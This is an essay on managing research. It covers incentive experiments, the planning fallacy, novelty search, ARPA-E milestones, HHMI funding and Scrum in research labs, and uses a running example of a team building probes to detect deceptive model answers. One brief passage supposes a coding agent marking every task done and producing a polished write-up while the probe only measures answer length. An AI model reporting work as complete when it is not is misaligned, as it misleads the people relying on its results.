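*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, by Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso, tests the kind of contract that Manso's model recommends. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing the location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar content and lemon content. These choices allowed more than six million combinations. After each period, the participant saw the profit and a hint from customers.

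In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent recipe for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried another location. The best location was the school, where customers wanted cheap, sweet, pink lemonade instead of the expensive, sour, green kind. Anyone who moved there had to change several things at once for the move to pay off.

Ederer and Manso paid five groups in different ways. In two groups, the game ended after period 10 for anyone who had made less than 800 francs (the experiment's currency). In one of those two, participants whose game ended early received 250 francs.

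| Payment | People | First-half choices outside the business district | Finished at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with a gate after period 10 | 71 | 47% | 45% of those who passed |
| The same, with a gate and consolation money | 78 | 59% | 65% of those who passed |

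People paid only for late profits explored the most and were the most likely to find the school. Those on a fixed wage could also explore without losing pay, but they had less reason to do it carefully, and 55 per cent of them kept good records of what they had tried, against 82 per cent of those paid for late profits. The gate removed most of the advantage of paying for late profits.

The last column leaves out the 13 people who failed the plain gate and the 21 who failed the one with consolation money. When Ederer and Manso used everyone's location at the end of period 10 instead, the plain gate still reduced the chance of finding the school, but the difference between the two gates was no longer statistically significant. The case for consolation money is therefore weaker than it looks in the table.

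The result also depends on where Ederer and Manso set the pass mark. A player could make 800 francs without leaving the business district, and they say that their prediction relies on this. Passing therefore showed that a stand was making money, but not that it had found the better business. Fewer than half of the players who passed the plain gate ever found it. A pass mark that only explorers could reach might have a different effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

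Ederer and Manso also ran a simpler game with 30 people, who chose where to look for gold in each of two periods. They could stay at home for free or pay a small amount to search one of two mountains. Mountain 1 held gold half the time. Mountain 2 held gold either in both periods or in neither. When Mountain 2 had a 35 per cent chance of holding gold, 24 of the 30 searched it first if only the second period counted towards their pay, compared with 9 if both periods did.

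When the chance was 5 per cent, ignoring early results left the employer worse off. In the first period 17 people stayed at home, and the employer's expected revenue after wages was 59 nuggets, compared with 76 under ordinary performance pay. Speculative research may well have odds nearer to 5 per cent than to 35. However, a rich Mountain 2 was worth only twice as much as Mountain 1, and people usually defend speculative projects by pointing to a much larger prize.

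The lemonade stand resembles research in that an unfamiliar method does worse at first than the familiar one, but it is far easier in other ways. Players got 20 results in about an hour, had one agreed measure of success, and knew from the letter what nobody had tried. A research team may wait a year for one ambiguous result. Players also worked alone, whereas in a later experiment with groups, Ederer found the most innovation when people received a mixture of individual and group rewards for long-term joint success. It is therefore reasonable to expect a gate to push researchers towards safe work, but there is no reason to expect an effect of the same size.

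Ederer and Manso repeated the main comparison with 70 people who rolled a die to determine their contract. Of those paid for late profits, 69 per cent finished at the school, against 39 per cent of those paid for all profits. Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a plan for an outside replication, with all five conditions in China and three in the United States. The registry still listed the trial as ongoing in March 2026, without results. Some caution is sensible until then, because *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018 held up when retested.

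### Predicting a completion date

A milestone with a date is only useful as a warning if the date was realistic. The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the “Planning Fallacy”*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. On average, the students who finished had predicted 34 days and took 56. Fewer than a third of all the students met their predicted date. More than half also missed the date they had given for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could.

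If a supervisor had treated each predicted date as a milestone, about 70 per cent of the students would have missed it. Since 33 of the 37 finished within two semesters of the survey, a missed date would have been poor evidence that a thesis was in trouble. Students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77), so the supervisor could have used the predictions to guess who would finish first, but not to guess when each student would finish.

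A thesis is real research, though small in scale, so this evidence is more relevant than the lemonade stand experiment. But these students had nearly finished and knew most of the remaining steps. A team that doesn't yet know its steps has less to base an estimate on, so its estimates would probably be worse.

To find out why people are so optimistic, Buehler and colleagues asked other students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were about how they planned to do the work, 3 per cent were about what might go wrong, and 7 per cent were about earlier assignments. The researchers then tried to correct this with 123 students who had to complete a one-hour computer tutorial within a week or two. One group just made a prediction. A second first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. A third also worked out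 when they would finish this time if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen.

Recalling the past did little by itself to reduce underestimation. On average, the first group took 1.3 days longer than predicted and the second took 1.0 day longer, whereas the third predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. But the third group's individual predictions were no more accurate. They were off by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 in the first group, because overestimates now balanced underestimates. A funder with 50 projects could gain from this exercise, since the errors would partly cancel out in the total budget, but a single team would still not know when it would finish.

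The exercise also requires experience with comparable projects. In *Planning Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about this one, but only if the project broadly resembles earlier ones. In a doctoral thesis on time estimates, Thomas found that people predicted better when they had already done all or much of the same task. The deception team could ask other groups how long they took to build a dataset of 10,000 answers, but nobody can tell it how long it usually takes to catch a model that has learned to evade probes.

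Deadlines can be useful even when predictions are poor. In the tutorial experiment, students given one week to do an hour of work finished after 4.3 days on average, while those given two weeks finished after 9.1 days. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported in 2002 that people who proofread several texts did best with evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else. This finding is close to the weaker claim for milestones, that periodic checkpoints help.

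However, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the experiment in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. This is evidence against using regular deadlines to improve people's work. It is less relevant to checkpoints where a team decides whether to change direction, since proofreaders don't make that kind of decision.

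### Listing the parts of a task

People may underestimate how long a task will take because they forget parts of it, so decomposition might make dates more realistic. Kruger and Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, asked people how many days they would need for their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates than those who didn't. Psychologists call listing a task's parts *unpacking*.

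The list helps because the shopper already knows the names. Someone who forgot an uncle when picturing the whole trip will probably remember him when writing the list and add an hour for his present. For a similar reason, the deception team might raise its estimate for the dataset from five weeks to seven if it lists two weeks to collect answers, three to label them and two to check the labels.

Suppose all the deceptive answers share a tell-tale phrase, and the team has to spend another six weeks producing new ones. Neither estimate included this step, and a more careful list wouldn't have added it, because nobody knew about it. Listing the steps helps planners recall what they know but have overlooked, so it helps most where the plan carries risk and least where it carries uncertainty.

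Listing the parts of a task doesn't always lengthen time estimates, even when the parts are familiar. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Estimates were shorter when quick parts of the job (italics and boldface) were mentioned than when no parts were. They were longest when a slow part (special phonetic characters) was mentioned, but not significantly longer than with no parts mentioned. In a later study, listing parts that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

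Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that a list directs attention to whatever is on it. Most people would first think of a survey, a dataset, a probe and a report for the deception project, so writing these down may not improve the schedule. A list of small, easy tasks could even make the schedule more optimistic.

Other results are mixed. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, asked online workers to unpack a to-do list and found no reduction in the bias. Carney (2023) reports in a conference poster that unpacking lengthens estimates only under *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, such as how long a familiar journey takes on a given day, and not under *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something. If that result holds up, unpacking won't lengthen estimates for the parts of a research plan that most need longer estimates. However, these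 experiments mostly concern estimates, and better estimates are only one reason to divide a research question into parts.

### Student teams and Scrum

Few experiments compare whole methods of managing a project. Saltz, Shamshurin and Crowston (2017), in *Comparing Data Science Project Management Methodologies via a Controlled Experiment*, had teams of students carry out a data science project using one of four approaches:

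- Scrum, with its fixed sprints.
- Kanban, in which a team moves tasks across a board and limits how many are in progress at once, without committing to finish them in a set period.
- CRISP-DM, a standard sequence for data projects that runs from understanding the problem and the data through modelling to evaluation and use, and allows a team to go back.
- No set method.

The Kanban teams did best and the Scrum teams did worst, with the CRISP-DM teams and the teams with no set method in between. So Scrum, which calls for the most short-term planning of the four, was less effective than letting the students organise themselves.

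One plausible reason is that a Scrum team has to estimate its tasks well enough to fill a sprint, and the planning studies suggest that students are bad at this. In data analysis, what a team learns from one chart can also make the next planned task pointless. A Kanban team can then switch to another task, but a Scrum team has already committed to delivering something by the end of the sprint.

The result is suggestive, but it comes from a single experiment. Members of a team share a result, so there are far fewer independent observations than students, and one unusually good or bad team can affect the overall finding. Students who are new to Scrum also spend part of a short course learning its rules, which an experienced team would already know. Teachers also expect students to be able to finish a course project. Reports from working research groups cover longer periods and harder problems,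 but they have no comparison group.

### Searching without an objective

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley raise a more radical objection to planning. They argue that measuring progress towards an ambitious goal can prevent anyone from reaching it. Their evidence in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) comes from simulated robots in mazes, each steered by a small neural network. The computer tests many networks, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this over many generations.

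In the ordinary version, "better" means that the robot ended its run closer to the exit. In the alternative, *novelty search*, it means that the robot ended up somewhere unlike the places where others had ended up. If *x* is a robot's final position, its novelty is

(1/*k*)(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ),

where *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the distances from *x* to the *k* nearest final positions among the current robots and a stored sample of earlier ones. The distance to the exit doesn't enter into this score. The computer only checks whether a robot has happened to reach the exit, and stops if so.

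Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times in each of two mazes. In the easier maze both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the ordinary search about 56,000. In the harder maze, a robot that heads for the exit runs into a dead end, and the real route leads away from the exit first. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of the 40 runs in this maze, the ordinary search in 3, and choosing networks at random in 4.

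In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to science, education and research funding. They argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious achievement rarely resemble it. One of their examples is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Stanley bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien face, which he would have rejected if he had been looking for a car. When Woolley and Stanley later gave a computer pictures from the site as targets, it mostly failed to reproduce them. For funders, this would imply that reviewers should back work because it is interesting, and not judge it by its progress towards a distant goal.

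The mazes give only limited support for this conclusion. Lehman and Stanley built the harder maze to be deceptive, so it shows that a measure of progress can mislead, but not how often this happens in research. The measure was also crude. Someone with a map would set a milestone at each corner of the true route, and a robot that followed them would get out quickly. The difficulty arises when planners have no map and choose a measure because it is convenient. The deception team would be in that position if it spent two years raising its probe's accuracy on simple lies while the methods that work on subtle lies started from a lower score.

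Researchers can also reason about a dead end. An engineer who saw robot after robot stop at the same wall would soon suspect that the wall was the problem, whereas the search program can only compare scores. Novelty search also took about 35,000 trials on average when it solved the harder maze, and no funder can pay for that many research projects.

Novelty is also a poor guide when there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed part of the maze's outer wall so that robots could wander into empty space, and novelty search then failed nearly every time as well. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like picking at random from the possible outcomes. That works well if there are few possible outcomes and the experimenter describes them usefully, such as by the robot's position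 in a closed maze.

Later systems mostly brought objectives back, but combined them with variety. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, divides possible solutions into types and keeps the best one of each, even if it is much worse than the best overall. Cully, Clune and colleagues used it that year to give a six-legged robot thousands of different ways to walk. When they damaged one of its legs, the robot could try several of these and, within about two minutes, find one that still worked. A search for only the fastest walk would have discarded most of these alternatives.

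Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, applied a related idea to video games in *First Return, Then Explore* (2021). Their program, Go-Explore, stores the places it has reached, goes back to a promising one and explores from there. It did very well at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before scoring any points, so the score gives almost no guidance at first.

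AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer programs. It keeps a varied collection of earlier programs to build on and scores each program with an automatic test. Such systems can keep many mediocre attempts because storing each one takes almost no resources. A research funder would have to pay salaries to continue an unpromising line of work, and would rarely have an automatic test of whether it had become promising.

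## Statistical studies of funders, laboratories and firms

A funder without an automatic test can hire someone to judge each project as it proceeds. ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's research agency, does this. Its records cover hundreds of projects that spent years on hard technical problems, which is much closer to real research than running a lemonade stand for an hour. But nobody randomly assigned the projects to different management styles, so differences in results may come from the researchers, the subject or the funding instead.

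### How ARPA-E runs a project

Since 2009, ARPA-E has funded energy research that industry considers too risky. It has supported more than 1,000 projects, according to ExecutiveGov. Its programme directors are scientists and engineers hired for three years. Each designs a programme around a technical target, recommends projects for it and then manages them.

One programme, SWITCHES, funded 14 projects to make power transistors from gallium nitride, silicon carbide or diamond instead of silicon. Its main target was a cost below 10 cents per ampere. The programme's tasks were to grow a base layer without cracks, add a semiconductor layer with the right properties, build working devices at rising voltages, and plan a route to market. Engineers already knew that these materials could in theory outperform silicon, but not whether anyone could make them well and cheaply enough.

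The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes how the agency manages such work. Awards averaged $2.3 million, and projects were planned to last between six months and four years. Before a project starts, the team and the director negotiate a budget, a timetable and technical milestones, including the go/no-go milestones that the agency's founding law requires. Every quarter the team reports on its progress and meets the director, who rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover.

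The director can then recommend more or less money, more or less time, different milestones, or termination. If a team has missed a milestone, the agency's staff try to find out why and what the team has learned. They may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If a team has met a milestone easily, the staff may make later ones harder.

Overseeing projects takes a lot of work. The National Academies reported that in SWITCHES, the director's staff had at least ten contacts a year with each team, including reviews, calls and site visits. At that rate, a director with 20 projects would need at least 200 contacts a year. Some milestones concern business rather than technology, and the National Academies warned that having to attract investors could burden an early-stage project before anyone knew whether its technology worked.

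ARPA-E sets aside all of a project's funding at the start, because Congress might eliminate the agency's budget the following year. Its teams can still lose their grant, but they don't have to win a new one every year, as they would under the one-period contracts that do worse in Manso's model.

### Missed, rewritten and cancelled

*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses ARPA-E's internal data. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney had earlier worked as consultants to the National Academies, analysing the agency's first six years. ARPA-E had started 471 projects by the end of 2015, and 234 of them had finished.

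Missing milestones was normal. Directors rated 55 per cent of project quarters green, 38 per cent yellow and 7 per cent red, and only 9 per cent of projects were green throughout. The ratings tended to persist from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

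Ratings fell more often than they rose. Combining the table with the overall share of each colour gives roughly 15 downgrades and 10 upgrades for every 100 quarterly ratings. The National Academies interpreted the table as showing that improvements were relatively more likely than setbacks. That is true of yellow projects, which were more than twice as likely to turn green as red, but most ratings were green, and a green rating cannot improve.

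Directors and teams often rewrote the plan. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17 per cent had such changes in a quarter or more of their reporting periods. Revisions were probably more common than these figures show, because the agency's database did not separately record changes to targets or dates. The average project gained half a year and $0.2 million, and Azoulay and colleagues note that budgets and timetables were more likely to grow than shrink.

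All this rewriting makes the colours hard to interpret. Suppose a team promises a battery that survives 1,000 charges, but the battery survives only 600. If the director lowers the target to 500, the project may go from red to green without the battery getting any better. The change might be a sensible response to what the team learned or a way to avoid an awkward decision. The National Academies say that to tell the difference, the agency would have to record why each milestone changed, and researchers would need some kind of control group.

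Outright cancellation was much rarer. The Congressional Research Service's *ARPA-E and the FY2016 Budget Request* (2015) cites news reports of 21 cancelled projects out of more than 400, and calls this an expected outcome for such an agency. The National Academies count 25 early terminations but give the number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another. Depending on which total is right, ARPA-E cancelled about one project in 18 or one in nine.

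Missing major milestones was the best predictor of termination. All but three of the terminated projects had a red rating in their last quarter. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the director who chooses the rating also recommends the termination, and is unlikely to rate a project green after deciding to end it.

About 39 per cent of projects, or around 90 or 170 depending again on the total, had at least one red quarter. ARPA-E terminated only 25 projects, so at least seven in ten of those with a red rating continued. The go/no-go milestones were formally gates, but in practice they worked more like checkpoints where the director could overrule a "no". That can be better, since an unreliable gate does most harm when its result is binding. Whether it was better here depends on the directors' judgement, which can't be assessed from these records because nobody continued the cancelled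 projects to see how they would have turned out.

Seven in ten projects changed director at least once, and Goldstein and Kearney found no significant link between a change and early termination. With only 25 terminations, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, so new directors may still be quicker to cancel a predecessor's projects, perhaps because they are less attached to them.

Goldstein and Kearney found that staff changed timetables more often than budgets and reacted more strongly to bad performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. For example, a three-year project cut to two years would typically do worse than one planned for two years from the start.

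They interpret this as the agency limiting its losses, and conclude that active management combined with a willingness to take risks can make public research funding more productive. Directors may well have spotted the weaker projects, but a cut could also cause low output by ending the work before the team had anything to publish. Separating these explanations would require comparing the cut projects with similarly troubled ones that directors weren't allowed to cut.

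Willingness to take risks is easier to document. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) reports that about half of ARPA-E's projects would not have been funded if the agency had ranked proposals by their reviewers' scores. Directors preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. On short-term measures, these projects did as well as the rest.

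This fits the idea that being able to stop a project makes it reasonable to start a riskier one, but doesn't prove it, because the agency actively managed all its projects. The low-scoring projects may have done well because directors managed them well or chose them well, or because reviewers' scores are poor predictors of how a project will go.

Comparisons with companies outside ARPA-E are also inconclusive. Hart and Kearney (2017) report in *ARPA-E* that companies the agency funded raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* describes a comparison of 25 ARPA-E start-ups with 1,262 others, which found that the ARPA-E start-ups had limited success in commercialising their technology. The agency objected that the comparison left out start-ups that came from university research it had sponsored. ARPA-E chose the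 companies it funded and gave them money as well as milestones, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the milestones.

### Why projects end early

A low cancellation rate could mean that a funder chooses good projects or that it is reluctant to stop bad ones. The Advanced Technology Program shared the cost of risky industrial research with US companies from 1990 to 2007. Of the 768 awards it had made by September 2004, 77 ended early. Lack of technical progress accounted for 14 per cent of those endings, or about 11 projects (1.4 per cent of all awards). Counting every early ending as a successful checkpoint would therefore overstate how often the programme stopped research because it wasn't working, since a company can run out of money or change its plans while the research is going well.

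In another federal scheme, Small Business Innovation Research, a much higher share of projects stopped early. *On the Failure of R&D Projects* covers 1,878 of its Phase II projects, of which 624, or a third, stopped before they were technically complete. Phase II normally follows a smaller grant to test an idea's feasibility, so these projects had already passed one gate. The count includes projects that companies gave up on themselves as well as those the funder stopped, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the scheme's officials were stricter than ARPA-E's.

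The most useful statistic for a milestone plan would be the share of projects stopped or redirected because of milestone results. ARPA-E comes closest to recording this, but its records don't include the reasons projects were stopped or redirected.

### Scientists with time to fail

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large US charity, takes almost the opposite approach. In the 1990s it appointed biomedical scientists for five years (terms are now seven years), usually renewed their appointments at least once, and let them change direction whenever they liked. Those who lost their appointment got money to wind down gradually. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, typically gives three- to five-year grants for a project with aims set out in advance, and scientists who have little to show by the end struggle to renew their grants.

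In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared HHMI and NIH funding in *Incentives and Creativity*, partly to test Manso's theory that people explore more when their funder tolerates early failure. They studied 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. A simple comparison would be unfair because HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so they used each scientist's earlier record to estimate their chance of being appointed, and gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled HHMI's choices.

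They also compared changes over time. Suppose the HHMI scientists published four papers a year before appointment and seven afterwards, while the weighted NIH group went from four to five. The estimated effect would be two papers a year, which is the HHMI group's gain of three minus the one that the NIH group gained without an appointment.

HHMI appointment raised the number of papers scientists published by an estimated 39 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The scientists also published 35 per cent more flops, defined as papers that were cited less than the least-cited paper they had written before their appointment, after allowing for the papers' ages.

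The main worry is that HHMI's panels, which read applications and know the field, may have noticed that someone was about to make a discovery when nothing in the publication record showed it. Neither the weighting nor the comparison over time would correct for that. The researchers cite the 35 per cent increase in flops as evidence against this, because a panel that was merely good at picking winners would have no reason to pick people who went on to fail more often. But someone who writes 39 per cent more papers of the same mixed quality will also write 39 per cent more bad ones, so the increase in flops is not by itself a sign of bolder work. The scientists' shift towards topics that were new to them is better evidence.

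HHMI also gives its scientists a good deal of money and prestige, either of which could help them publish. Everyone in the study had an outstanding record, so the results don't show what an average research group would do with five years of freedom. Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the view that scientists need short review cycles to stay productive.

### When the stages are known

In protein laboratories, by contrast, the steps of each project are known. *Exploit or Explore?* studies laboratories that work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. To do this with X-rays, scientists copy the gene, get cells to make the protein, purify it, grow crystals and measure how the crystals scatter the rays. A protein can fail at any stage, but everyone agrees on what the stages are and whether a protein has passed them.

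A laboratory that has processed hundreds of proteins can also estimate how much reaching a milestone raises the chance of success. If there are four uncertain stages and half the proteins pass each one, a new protein has about a 6 per cent chance of yielding a structure. Once it has passed two stages, the chance is 25 per cent. The first claim about milestones, that completing a step brings a project measurably closer to its goal, holds for this kind of work.

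The laboratories still had to choose between work similar to past successes and less familiar work, which is the choice in the study's title. Knowing the stages of a project doesn't tell anyone which projects to start. It also didn't help anyone foresee the field's biggest advance, which wasn't among the laboratories' stages. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many structures accurately from a protein's sequence, without a crystal, after learning from structures that laboratories had determined over decades.

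### Strict gates and bent ones

Companies have used stage-gate reviews for decades to develop new products, often without knowing in advance what they will end up making. A 2008 study of such companies by Rajesh Sethi and Zafar Iqbal found that projects were less flexible when managers strictly enforced the criteria at each gate. Inflexible teams were more likely to fail to learn during development, which especially harmed the market performance of novel products.

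This is probably because a gate's criteria describe the product as people imagined it at the start. A team that discovers halfway through that customers want something else must either change the product and risk failing the next gate, or pass the gate with a product fewer people will buy. This problem rarely arises with a new version of a familiar product. The study can't rule out that managers enforced the criteria more strictly on projects that already looked troubled, but the first explanation is plausible and applies to research too.

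Managers also make the opposite mistake and let struggling projects continue. Klingebiel (2021), in *How to Get Better at Killing Bad Projects*, reports that even large firms with well-established gates are tempted to bend the requirements for such projects, especially requirements about future users. These are vague and easy to argue over, whereas technical problems are visible to everyone.

The two findings are compatible, because a firm could enforce the criteria that are easy to measure and bend the ones that matter most. The funder of the deception project could do the same. It would notice if the probe caught only 80 per cent of deceptive answers instead of 95, but would find it much easier to overlook that no developer had a use for the probe.

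### Why ARPA-E and HHMI can both be right

ARPA-E checks on its researchers every quarter and HHMI leaves its researchers alone for years, yet each seems to have some success. One reason is that they fund different work. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA approach is best for existing technologies that few people have explored and that have a lot of room to improve. The SWITCHES transistors are a good example, and progress on them can be measured in cost per ampere. A biologist who wants to know how a cell repairs its DNA may have no comparable measure.

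The two organisations also leave the exploring to different people. At HHMI the scientist decides what to try, so a reviewer who punishes an early failure discourages the person who needs to take the risk. At ARPA-E the director makes much of that choice when designing a programme and picking its projects. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the directors are the ones who need a tolerance for failure. A director who backs 20 risky projects can cancel two and still have 18, and will leave after a few years anyway, so has little reason to avoid risk. The researchers on a cancelled project are worse off, and ARPA-E's records don't show how many good ideas they held back because they expected to miss a milestone.

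Finally, ARPA-E's milestones can change. A team that learns something unexpected can discuss it with a technical expert within three months and agree on a new target. The system that HHMI outperformed was different, with fixed aims and unforgiving renewals. Nobody has directly compared HHMI's approach with ARPA-E's, so one might do better at the other's work. An ideal comparison would randomly assign similar researchers to each.

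Renegotiation depends on having someone competent to negotiate with. Latitude Media's *Most of the projects DOE canceled are still in limbo* reports that the Energy Department as a whole, of which ARPA-E is a small part, has effectively frozen projects by failing to respond when they reach milestones that should unlock more funding. A prompt reply might not be enough for the deception team. If its probe failed on unfamiliar kinds of deception in month 14, the team would need a director who understood the subject well enough to recognize the failure as a discovery and had the authority to rewrite the plan for the remaining ten months.

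## Research groups that adopted software project methods

ARPA-E's directors review their teams every quarter, and a team can spend weeks on a dead end before the next review. Software teams that use Scrum check their work every day and replan at least once a month. Since 2006, several research groups have adopted all or parts of Scrum to manage themselves. They set their own tasks and can change them without a funder's permission. Their experience therefore tests the weaker claim for milestones, that regular checkpoints help even when nobody can plan the steps in advance.

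### One week on a Scrum board

Suppose the deception team tries Scrum in month 9. It has its dataset of 10,000 answers, in which the model either states a fact truthfully or lies about it on instruction. Two researchers plan a two-week sprint to find out whether a probe trained on these answers also works when the model hides its own mistakes. They put each task on a board, a shared chart with columns for work to do, in progress and done. Together they have 20 working days, and they plan tasks for 16 of them.

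| Task | Estimate on Monday | On Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the probe on the full dataset | 2 days | Done |
| Test it on answers that hide a mistake | 3 days | Done |
| Repeat the test on two larger models | 5 days | Pointless for now |
| Tune the probe's settings | 4 days | Pointless for now |
| Write up the results | 2 days | Pointless for now |

The test results arrive on Wednesday evening. The probe classifies 96 per cent of the familiar answers correctly but only 53 per cent of the new ones, against 50 per cent for guessing. On Thursday one researcher notices that the lies in the dataset are mostly shorter than the honest answers, and that a rule using only length classifies 90 per cent of the answers correctly. The probe may have learned to recognise short answers. The team has no reason to tune the probe or try it on larger models until it has a new dataset in which the lies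 are as long as the truths.

By Friday the sprint is half over, and the board shows 5 of the 16 planned days of work as done. Finding the fault was the most valuable work of the week, but it has no card because nobody planned it.

The researchers estimated the retraining well because they had trained probes before. They couldn't have estimated how long it would take to find out why the probe failed, which took a day but might have taken a month. Scrum teams usually decide how much work to take on based on how much they finished in earlier sprints, which works only if the new tasks resemble the old ones. For unfamiliar problems, many software teams use a *spike*, a task with a time limit instead of an estimate. The researchers could have given themselves two days to look for the fault and then decided whether to go on.

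Some student researchers at Northwestern University estimated better than this argument suggests. In *Agile Research Studios*, Zhang, Easterday and colleagues (2017) compared the effort that students planned for each two-week sprint with the hours they reported working. The two were within 20 per cent of each other in 59 of 84 sprints. But the students put off 468 of their 2,003 tasks to a later sprint, and someone who plans ten hours, works ten hours and postpones the unfinished tasks counts as accurate on this measure. Also, much of the work was designing and building software, which is what Scrum was made for.

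Scrum teams agree beforehand what "done" means, so nobody counts half-tested code as finished. The deception team's board listed the test as done once it had run. A researcher who went straight on to the larger models would have cleared more cards than the one who stopped to look at the answers. The team could instead count the test as done only when it can explain the result, but then the card might stay open for months.

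Many of the Northwestern students had a similar problem at first. They spent too long on complex software features that mattered little to the research, and learned with mentoring to run small tests of their research questions instead. *Adapting the scrum framework for agile project management in science* (Senabre Hidalgo, 2019) describes another solution, from an interviewed researcher whose team singled out a promising result every two weeks and called it a "minimal viable finding". This counts learning as output, but assumes there is something to find every two weeks.

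A single result made three of the five cards pointless, as good early tests often do. Scrum allows a team to change its tasks during a sprint if they still serve the sprint's goal, and to cancel a sprint whose goal no longer makes sense. It therefore helps to state the goal as a question, because "Does the probe work on hidden mistakes?" still makes sense after Wednesday's result and "test the probe on three models" doesn't. But if the first result of every sprint changes the rest of the plan, the team wastes the time it spends filling the board. Kanban then suits the work better, as Saltz and colleagues' experiment with students also suggested.

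The new dataset will take six weeks, so it won't fit into a sprint either, but the team can divide the work into two-week pieces because it has built a dataset before. It is harder to divide the thinking that might produce a better idea of what deception looks like inside a model. One researcher Senabre Hidalgo interviewed called the two-week period "a bit arbitrary" outside the technology industry, but found sprints useful for preparing workshops about a month ahead.

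Groups have tried opposite ways of protecting time for slow work. Gureckis (2024), in *Running my science lab like a startup for a year*, describes two-week sprints in his psychology laboratory, separated by two or three weeks meant for learning and undirected exploration. In Dalhousie University's *Adapting Scrum for Empirical Research Projects*, a researcher says it was a mistake to leave such work out of the sprints, because it spilled into people's free time. That team learned to put studying and writing on the board with its other tasks. Both arrangements set aside time for slow work, but neither provides a way to estimate how much an idea will need.

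Coding agents write and run programs on request, and AI companies now use them widely. They could ease some of these strains and worsen others. If an agent can set up the test on hidden mistakes in an afternoon, the team has little reason to estimate how long it will take and can run it before planning anything that depends on the result. The new dataset may still take weeks if people have to check the labels. An agent could also finish all five cards by Tuesday night, and the team would have a polished write-up and every card marked done, even though the probe only measures length. The groups described here developed their methods before such agents were in common use, so we can't tell from their reports which effect is larger.

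### What the groups kept and dropped

One of the earliest research groups to adopt software project methods used Scrum without sprints. *Adapting Scrum to Managing a Research Group* (Hicks and Foster, 2010) describes four years of managing computer science doctoral students at the University of Maryland. The two professors had been meeting each student once or twice a week, which worked until they had about ten students between them. Half-hour meetings were too long for a progress report and too short for a technical problem. A struggling student could lose two weeks before either professor intervened firmly.

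Hicks and Foster called their version of Scrum SCORE, for "Scrum for Research". Three times a week the whole group stood for 15 minutes while each person reported what they had done, what was in their way and what they would do next. Anyone who needed to discuss the research itself arranged a separate meeting, which could last 15 minutes or three hours. Hicks and Foster credit much of the method's success to keeping the two kinds of meeting separate. When people began having technical discussions in the status meetings in autumn 2007, the meetings grew to nearly 30 minutes and people became bored.

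The group considered meeting daily, as Scrum teams do, but everyone thought that was too often. It also tried a monthly meeting, modelled on Scrum's sprint planning, where every student was to present results and plans for 15 minutes. This meeting was the part of the method most like a milestone, since it set a fixed date by which everyone had to have something to show. The professors dropped it after a couple of months because students were presenting results too early and nobody enjoyed sitting through ten talks. After that, students gave talks when they had finished something.

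The Centre for the Evaluation of Complexity Across the Nexus (CECAN), a larger and looser organisation, kept even less of Scrum. Founded in 2016, it brought together more than 50 people from 14 British organisations to study how to evaluate policies on food, energy, water and the environment. Senabre Hidalgo observed its activities for six months, analysed 43 of its online task boards and interviewed 17 people, including seven outsiders who had used agile methods elsewhere.

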